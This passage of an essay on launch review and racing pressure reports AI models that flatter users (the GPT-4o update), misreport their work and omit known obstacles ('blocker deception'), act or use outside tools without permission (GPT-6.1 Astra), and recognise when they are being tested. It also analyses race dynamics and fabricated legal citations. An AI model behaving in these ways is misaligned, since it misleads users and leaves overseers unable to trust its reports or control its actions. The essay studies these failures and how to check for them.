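Next, the company runs an A/B test. If the fault is one that users dislike, such as rudeness, only 20 percent of faulty updates might do well in the test, compared with 80 percent of sound ones. Among the updates that worried testers, 12 faulty and 144 sound ones would then do well. A good result therefore lowers the chance of a fault to about 8 percent, and launching may be reasonable.

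But if the fault is flattery, 90 percent of faulty updates might do well on the test. Then 54 faulty and 144 sound updates would do well. An update that did well would have a 27 percent chance of being faulty, slightly higher than before the test, so a good result should not reassure anybody.

OpenAI could have spent a few days measuring what made the testers uneasy, for instance by comparing how often the old and new versions agreed with users who were plainly wrong. This seems obvious in hindsight, but the testers were talking about tone and style at the time, so the company might have measured a feature of style instead, such as how often the model used exclamation marks.

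### Withdrawal in four days

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, a day after it began. It then monitored early use for two days, mostly after all the intended users had the update. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

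The rollback began four days after the rollout started, which is fairly quick. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because the small A/B test had already given the wrong result. The fault raised users' ratings, so the ratings were a poor way to detect it.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
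- It would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to testers' judgement.
- In some cases, it would let volunteers try a version before launch and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not proactively announced this one because it expected the effects to be small.

Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, found the company's first statement "relatively thin" but compared this later account to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails. However, the company is describing its own mistake, and the account doesn't name the person who approved the launch.

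The promise about small updates seems to have had some effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports separate safety results for an October update, including sections on hallucination and deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an addendum for another update to Luna three weeks later. Publishing the results doesn't prove that bad results would have stopped either update.

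### Launch review at an AI laboratory

AI laboratories also have to consider whether a model could help someone do serious harm, and whether it will act safely when it uses software on its own. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached this view after its own tests. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

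OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. Under a rule that requires proof of danger before a delay, the release could have gone ahead on schedule. With GPT-4o, the uneasy testers had in effect needed to show that something was wrong.

Before staff could use Astra, OpenAI also required it to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests how well a model's behaviour matches what people want it to do. Checking this early makes sense because a model that can run programs and use websites can cause damage inside the company long before any customer sees it. OpenAI held back some large training runs until it had set higher safety and security requirements for them, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

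The published evidence for a launch is usually a system card, a report on how the model performed in tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among other things, hallucinations in cases users had flagged, the model's behaviour when its search tool is broken, and a simulation based on the company's internal coding work. Flagged cases are a good way to compare two versions of a model on known problems, but, like complaints, they are a biased sample.

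The card also includes evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Their results can influence a launch, but testing a model does not by itself give them the authority to stop its release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, based on the Journal's story, describes this as a rare case of a major AI developer abandoning a launch over safety concerns. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the company confirmed the decision the same day and gave no new date.

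The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help. But it did worse on alignment tests in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, and tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* explains that the company wants a model that respects its limits but keeps working when a task gets hard. A model that stops to ask about everything is safe but not very useful. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", and training a model to give up less often could plausibly also make it less likely to ask first,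 but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

Inaccurate reports can cancel out an improvement in ability. Suppose the old model fails at 50 of 1,000 tasks and reports 40 of those failures, so the user is unaware of ten. If the new model fails at only 40 but reports just 24, the user is unaware of 16. The new model makes fewer errors, but users miss more of them because they often decide what to check by reading the model's summary.

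| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to release | Good offline results, and users liked it | Better writing and more success on long tasks |
| Warning | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off | Worse results than its predecessor on alignment tests |
| Decision | Launch | No public release |
| What followed | Rollback began four days after the rollout started | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |

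The GPT-6.1 Astra case is only partial evidence that OpenAI learned its lesson from GPT-4o. OpenAI kept its promise to treat a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. It had also promised to act on qualitative warnings when the numbers looked good, but the Astra case didn't test that promise because the alignment results were bad. The two models also posed different risks. OpenAI could replace a flattering chatbot within a day, but going back to an old model doesn't recover files that an agent has deleted without permission.

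### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. According to Digital Trends, the company treats that pause as separate from the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra.

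The results for GPT-6.2 make the earlier decision harder to interpret. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent that can't run half of a program's tests might report that the program is finished without saying so. This fault is close to one of the two that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

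The fault may have been much milder in the new models, or OpenAI may have cared more about agents exceeding their authority. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show which explanation is right, because it leaves out how far GPT-6.2 Astra had improved on the version OpenAI shelved. An outsider would need the results for all three models on the same tests, and the threshold OpenAI applied to each.

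OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discloses the problem in a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". A customer who reads it knows to ask an agent what went wrong or, better, to check the work directly. But most people who use an agent won't read a system card, just as few listeners would check the Post's podcasts against the original stories.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the new models, unlike GPT-6 Astra, reached ChatGPT Work (a version of ChatGPT for professional tasks), OpenAI's coding tool Codex and outside developers on the same day. The company planned to restrict one configuration that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small approved group. That limits misuse, but it doesn't reduce the number of ordinary users who receive an incomplete report in the first few days.

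OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi concludes that similar scores probably hide a decline. That is hard to establish from the scores alone, but they are a poorer guide to a model's behaviour at work if it behaves differently during tests. OpenAI could measure the difference by auditing a random sample of finished tasks after release and comparing the share of unreported obstacles with the share in its tests.

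## Why checks are skipped when a rival may publish first

The Washington Post and OpenAI both had warnings before they released the podcast and the GPT-4o update. An organisation may override a warning because it thinks the warning is wrong, or because it accepts the warning but thinks waiting would be worse. Even a company that would prefer everybody to check can decide that waiting is worse when a rival is about to release something similar.

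### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are using AI to write a guide to the same new tax law, and customers will buy whichever guide comes out first. The first firm to publish earns $100,000 and the other earns nothing. If they publish on the same day, each earns $50,000. A firm that skips checking its guide can publish a day sooner, but has a 10 percent chance of an error that costs it R dollars in refunds and lost customers.

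If R is 200, skipping costs 20 on average. One firm's average earnings are then:

| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | 50 | 0 |
| Firm skips | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

The firm earns 30 more by skipping the checks, whatever the rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both skip and earn 30 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

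Whatever the rival does, skipping the check gains the firm 50 and costs it 0.1 × R, so skipping is better only if R is below 500. This is the earlier rule for when review pays for itself, applied to a perfect check whose only cost is a delay worth 50. But the delay costs a firm money only if the other firm doesn't wait too, so the two could avoid that cost by both checking.

The threshold of 500 depends on how the payoff is split, how many firms compete, and how many errors the check catches. If the loser still earned 30 and the winner 70, skipping would gain only 20, and both firms would check at any R above 200. With five firms, a tie would pay 20 each and a firm that skipped alone would gain 80, so R would have to exceed 800 to keep them all checking. If the check catches only 70 percent of errors, skipping it adds 7 percentage points of risk rather than 10, and the threshold rises from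 500 to about 714.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more general version of this problem. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it notes that its model can apply to other races in which finishing first is a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

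The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one of them then lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth s × e to it. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It has no reason to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss:

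s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
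|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

These percentages come from an invented scale and don't estimate any real risk, but the direction of the effects carries over. Enmity raises the danger. Extra teams also raise it here, though they can lower it if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. More surprisingly, information raises the danger too, because teams that know they are close together cut their precautions to get ahead.

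When all teams know each other's capability, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it has no lead, it takes no precautions. The second team could catch up with a leader that is 0.3 ahead only by taking no precautions, and winning that way would be worthless because a disaster would be certain.

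Anthropic adopted a rule of roughly this form in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The case for such a condition is that a company that pauses alone may lose its position without making anyone safer, since users will get their AI from a competitor that didn't pause. The case against it is that the commitment lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If every company adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause, because only one can be well ahead of all the others.

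### What the models leave out

Both models describe a race that happens once, but most firms compete repeatedly. Suppose that R is 200, both firms have always checked, and each will stop checking for good if the other ever skips. A firm that skips now gains 30 and then loses 20 in every later round. If there is always a 60 percent chance of another round, it can expect 1.5 more rounds, so its expected future loss is also 30. If the chance is higher, checking is the better choice. The threat to stop checking works only if each firm can tell whether the other skipped. When a guide comes out a day early, the rival's editors may have skipped the check, or they may have worked through the night.

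Reputation can push R above 500 for a firm whose customers pay for accuracy. It has less effect if one publisher's errors make readers trust every publisher less, because the publishers that checked their work then share the penalty. In a March 2026 survey of 307 American consumers by the research firm Gartner (2026), 49 percent agreed that generative AI had made the available content worse.

Firms also differ in what they can lose. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have different capabilities but the same enmity, and the two firms above are identical. Suppose an error would cost an established publisher 800 and a start-up at most 100, which is all it has. The start-up does better by skipping the check, while the publisher does better by checking, so the start-up always publishes first. The publisher earns nothing, and customers buy only unchecked guides.

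The largest omission is harm to other people. A disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* hurts the team that causes it as much as its rivals, but a publisher doesn't pay its readers' tax penalties. If an error costs the firm 200 and its customers 1,000, skipping the check causes an average loss of 120, and the firm counts only 20 of that. The firm's gain of 50 is its rival's loss, so society is no richer unless customers benefit from getting the guide a day sooner.

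### Targets and launch dates

Inside a company, the people who check work usually experience competition as a target or a deadline. In a 2026 survey by the Content Marketing Institute and MarketingProfs, 65 percent of marketers said they had been under pressure over the past year to publish faster, according to the Russian marketing site Sostav, which cites the business magazine Inc. Marketers said the results included burnout, less original ideas and more formulaic writing. None of these is a factual error, so the survey doesn't show that the pressure led marketers to skip checks.

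It also found that senior people saw more of the benefits. Among heads of marketing departments, 38 percent thought faster production had made their team more effective and 27 percent reported burnout. Among the specialists who worked on the content, 22 percent thought their team was more effective and 48 percent reported burnout. An executive who sets an output target may not know the harm it does. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed nearly tripled at the software company that told its engineers to double their output of them.

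Other surveys deal more directly with the decision to release. In one commissioned by Optimizely (2026), which sells marketing software, 25 percent of 2,003 marketing leaders said that under deadline pressure they frequently or always publish AI content they know is not fully on-brand. Such content may still be accurate, but it falls short of the respondents' own standard.

Outright neglect seems to be rarer. *69% of Marketers Are Publishing More AI Content Than Last Year* (Allsopp, 2026) describes a survey of 301 people by Ahrefs, another seller of marketing software. *Ahrefs finds 7% of AI-using marketers publish mostly unedited AI content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 3 percent trust AI text without human review. But marketers can edit a text without checking its facts, and some may be reluctant to admit that they do neither.

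A launch date can shorten testing without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose a company allows ten weeks to build a product and four to test it, and announces the launch for the end of week 14. If building takes 13 weeks, one week is left for testing. If testers find a serious fault that week, the company will also be more reluctant to delay the launch because it has already told its customers the date.

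In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had become shorter and less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testing took six months for GPT-4 and days for the model o3, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to the newspaper's sources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious.

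OpenAI replied that automated tests had reduced the time it needed, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. Automation may well save time on existing tests, since a computer can put 10,000 fixed questions to a model in an afternoon, but testers still need time with the model to find faults that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI began rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update 13 days after the newspaper's report, and none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. Companies sometimes resist the pressure to release, however, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

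### Exceptions and late signatures

Exceptions tend to become routine because a skipped check usually does no visible harm. If each unchecked release has a 10 percent chance of a serious error, a team that skips the check five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing no serious errors, and it can then cite that record to justify skipping the check a sixth time.

People may keep skipping checks even after someone catches an error before release. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who used Claude to write a brief. A clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, and the judge found seven more quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The lawyer had treated the clerk's findings as a list of corrections rather than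 as evidence that the draft was unreliable.

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a worse case in New York. A defence lawyer submitted three filings with invented citations, one of them while the court was deciding whether to punish him for the others. In his main brief, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Further rounds of AI review add little if each misses the same errors.

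A reviewer may also depend on the people who want the release. At the Post, the product review team recommended launching the podcast. In a Delaware case, out-of-town lawyers sent their local colleague a brief that contained invented authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, he said he had received it at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two. The local lawyer's sign-off established who was responsible for the brief, but he had little time to review it.

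### Who pays for escaped errors

Courts provide the best public record of penalties for unchecked AI work. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, up from about 1,200 in early April, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) still put the total at more than 2,000 in mid-November.

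Some of these decisions contain only a warning, not a sanction, and in a few the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the lawyers' cases, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, including awards of legal fees. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, a national record according to an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).

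KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) suggests that the publicity has had little effect. Cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. But lawyers were also using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students working at firms for the summer, used it on the job, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the share with invented citations could be falling even as the number of cases rises.

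A lawyer's carelessness often harms other people. In the New York case, the court entered a default judgment, so the client lost because of the lawyer's conduct. The opposing lawyer, who had exposed the fake citations, asked for $43,086.59 in fees and costs. The court found the hours and rates generally reasonable but awarded $38,877.59, mainly because the offender had limited means, which left the opposing lawyer about $4,200 short.

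Judges can make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal court that issued an order referring to a case and witnesses that did not exist. A law clerk had used AI to write the draft, and the court said the draft should never have gone onto the docket. The appeals court threw out the resulting injunction and reassigned the case to a new judge, so both sides have to argue it again.

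Outside the courts, the cost of errors that escape review is harder to trace. Southern (2026), in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, relays a Guardian report that demand for freelancers to repair AI-generated work is growing, and that freelancers complain clients offer too little for it. If a client pays $50 for a repair that takes $200 worth of a freelancer's time, the freelancer bears most of the cost of the check the client skipped.

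### Whether the penalties are large enough

In the two-firm example, firms check only if R is more than five times the prize for finishing first. A $3,000 penalty would therefore make them check only if the prize were below $600, and a $110,000 penalty only if it were below $22,000. These limits assume that every error leads to a penalty. If one in four does, they fall to $150 and $5,500.

Most lawyers who skip the check are saving time rather than racing a rival, but the tradeoff is similar. If confirming that a cited case exists takes two minutes, checking the 60 cases in the New York brief would take two hours and cost $1,150 at the $575 hourly rate that the court accepted for the opposing lawyer. A $3,000 fine would need to be at least 38 percent likely to justify that cost. Reading the cases at ten minutes each would cost $5,750, so even a certain fine wouldn't by itself justify reading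 them.

Suspension is a much stronger deterrent than a fine. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A lawyer who billed ten hours a month for work in that court would lose $34,500 in addition to the fine. Confirming the citations would be worthwhile even if the chance of this penalty were only about 3 percent. But Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, and people who represent themselves have no licence to suspend.

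Courts have also said they would have been more lenient if lawyers had promptly admitted their mistakes. This reduces the expected penalty for skipping the check, though probably not by much, and gives lawyers a reason to correct an error before a judge relies on it.

### What keeps a gate in place

A reviewer who can stop a release should not earn a bonus for launching it or work for somebody who does. The reviewer also needs to receive the work early enough to read it. If a senior manager can overrule the reviewer, the manager's name should go on the release.

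Criteria written beforehand help because delay looks most damaging when a rival is about to publish. An editor who decided in January not to run any story naming a suspect on one source doesn't have to estimate how much damage a delay would do while a story is breaking. However, an organisation can rewrite its criteria, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A company could at least stop the team behind a release from changing the criteria for it, and require any change to be published.

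A log of exceptions should record who allowed each one, why, and whether an error turned up later. By the rule of three, 30 unchecked releases without an error are still compatible with a 10 percent error rate, so a manager who wants to make the exception permanent because nothing has gone wrong usually has far too little evidence. If logged exceptions rise from two in January to 20 in June, the organisation has changed its policy without deciding to.

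An industry rule can penalise skipping a check, whether or not an error follows. In the two-firm example with R at 200, a firm earns 30 more by skipping than by checking. If an inspector discovers one in four skipped checks, a fine above 120 makes checking the better choice for both firms. Each then earns 50 instead of 30, so each should welcome the rule, provided that it also binds the other.

The rule has to concern something an inspector can observe. Some courts require lawyers to label AI-assisted filings, but Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, told KIOS that the labels will become useless as AI is built into nearly all the software that lawyers use. A rule without a penalty may also change little. When an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models, OpenAI continued to do so.

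Liability makes a firm count other people's losses. If the firm had to repay the 1,000 its customers lose from an error in the tax guide, R would rise from 200 to 1,200 and checking would be the better choice. But if customers recovered only a quarter of their losses, because most either never traced the problem to the guide or didn't think a lawsuit was worth the trouble, R would be 450 and skipping the check would still be the better choice. Awards like the one in New York pay people who find errors, which makes it more likely that somebody will look for them.

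Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more OpenAI researchers would have left otherwise, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is one outsider's opinion, but researchers who are hard to replace have more leverage than most reviewers.

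### When skipping is right, and when a faster check is better

Delay can harm customers as well as the firm. Suppose a software company has a patch for a security hole that attackers are using to break into 20 customers' systems a day. The patch has a 2 percent chance of being faulty and crashing 1,000 customers' systems, and a three-day review would catch 70 percent of such faults. The review would prevent 14 crashes on average and allow 60 break-ins. Unless a crash is much worse than a break-in, the company should release the patch at once, preferably to a small group first.

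The patch differs from the tax guide because customers are the ones who gain from its quick release. A company that mainly wants to beat its rival has an incentive to present its own gain as the customers' gain, so it should have to say who is worse off during the delay, and by how much. In a PhotoShelter (2026) survey of 388 marketing and creative professionals, 46 percent said content gets stuck in review, and 70 percent said delays in review and approval affect work that brings in revenue. These are costs to their employers, but lost revenue is not evidence that anyone else was harmed. PhotoShelter also has an interest in the findings because it sells software for managing such content.

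Some checks also catch too little to justify the wait. If the tax firms' check caught only one error in ten, skipping it would add 1 percentage point of risk, and checking would be worthwhile only if R were above 5,000. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main risks to test for before launch. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought downgrading deception was a mistake, according to Fortune (2025). But a safety researcher outside OpenAI told the magazine that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that dealing with misuse through the company's terms of service seemed reasonable. If the researcher is right, a mandatory test could mostly produce delay and false reassurance.

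A faster check is often the better solution. Suppose the tax firms automate their checks, so that a firm that skips takes the lead only one time in five and otherwise ties. With R still at 200, skipping now gains a firm 10 and loses it 20, so both firms check without any rule or fine. Automation suits the lawyers' problem well, because a computer can look up 60 citations in seconds. Hicks's employer, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. A simple lookup would have caught the 14 nonexistent cases in the New York brief.

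Some testing can also be done before a model is finished, and OpenAI says it has given outside testers access to early versions of its models for this purpose. A company that does this has to repeat the important tests on the final version, because later training can introduce new faults.
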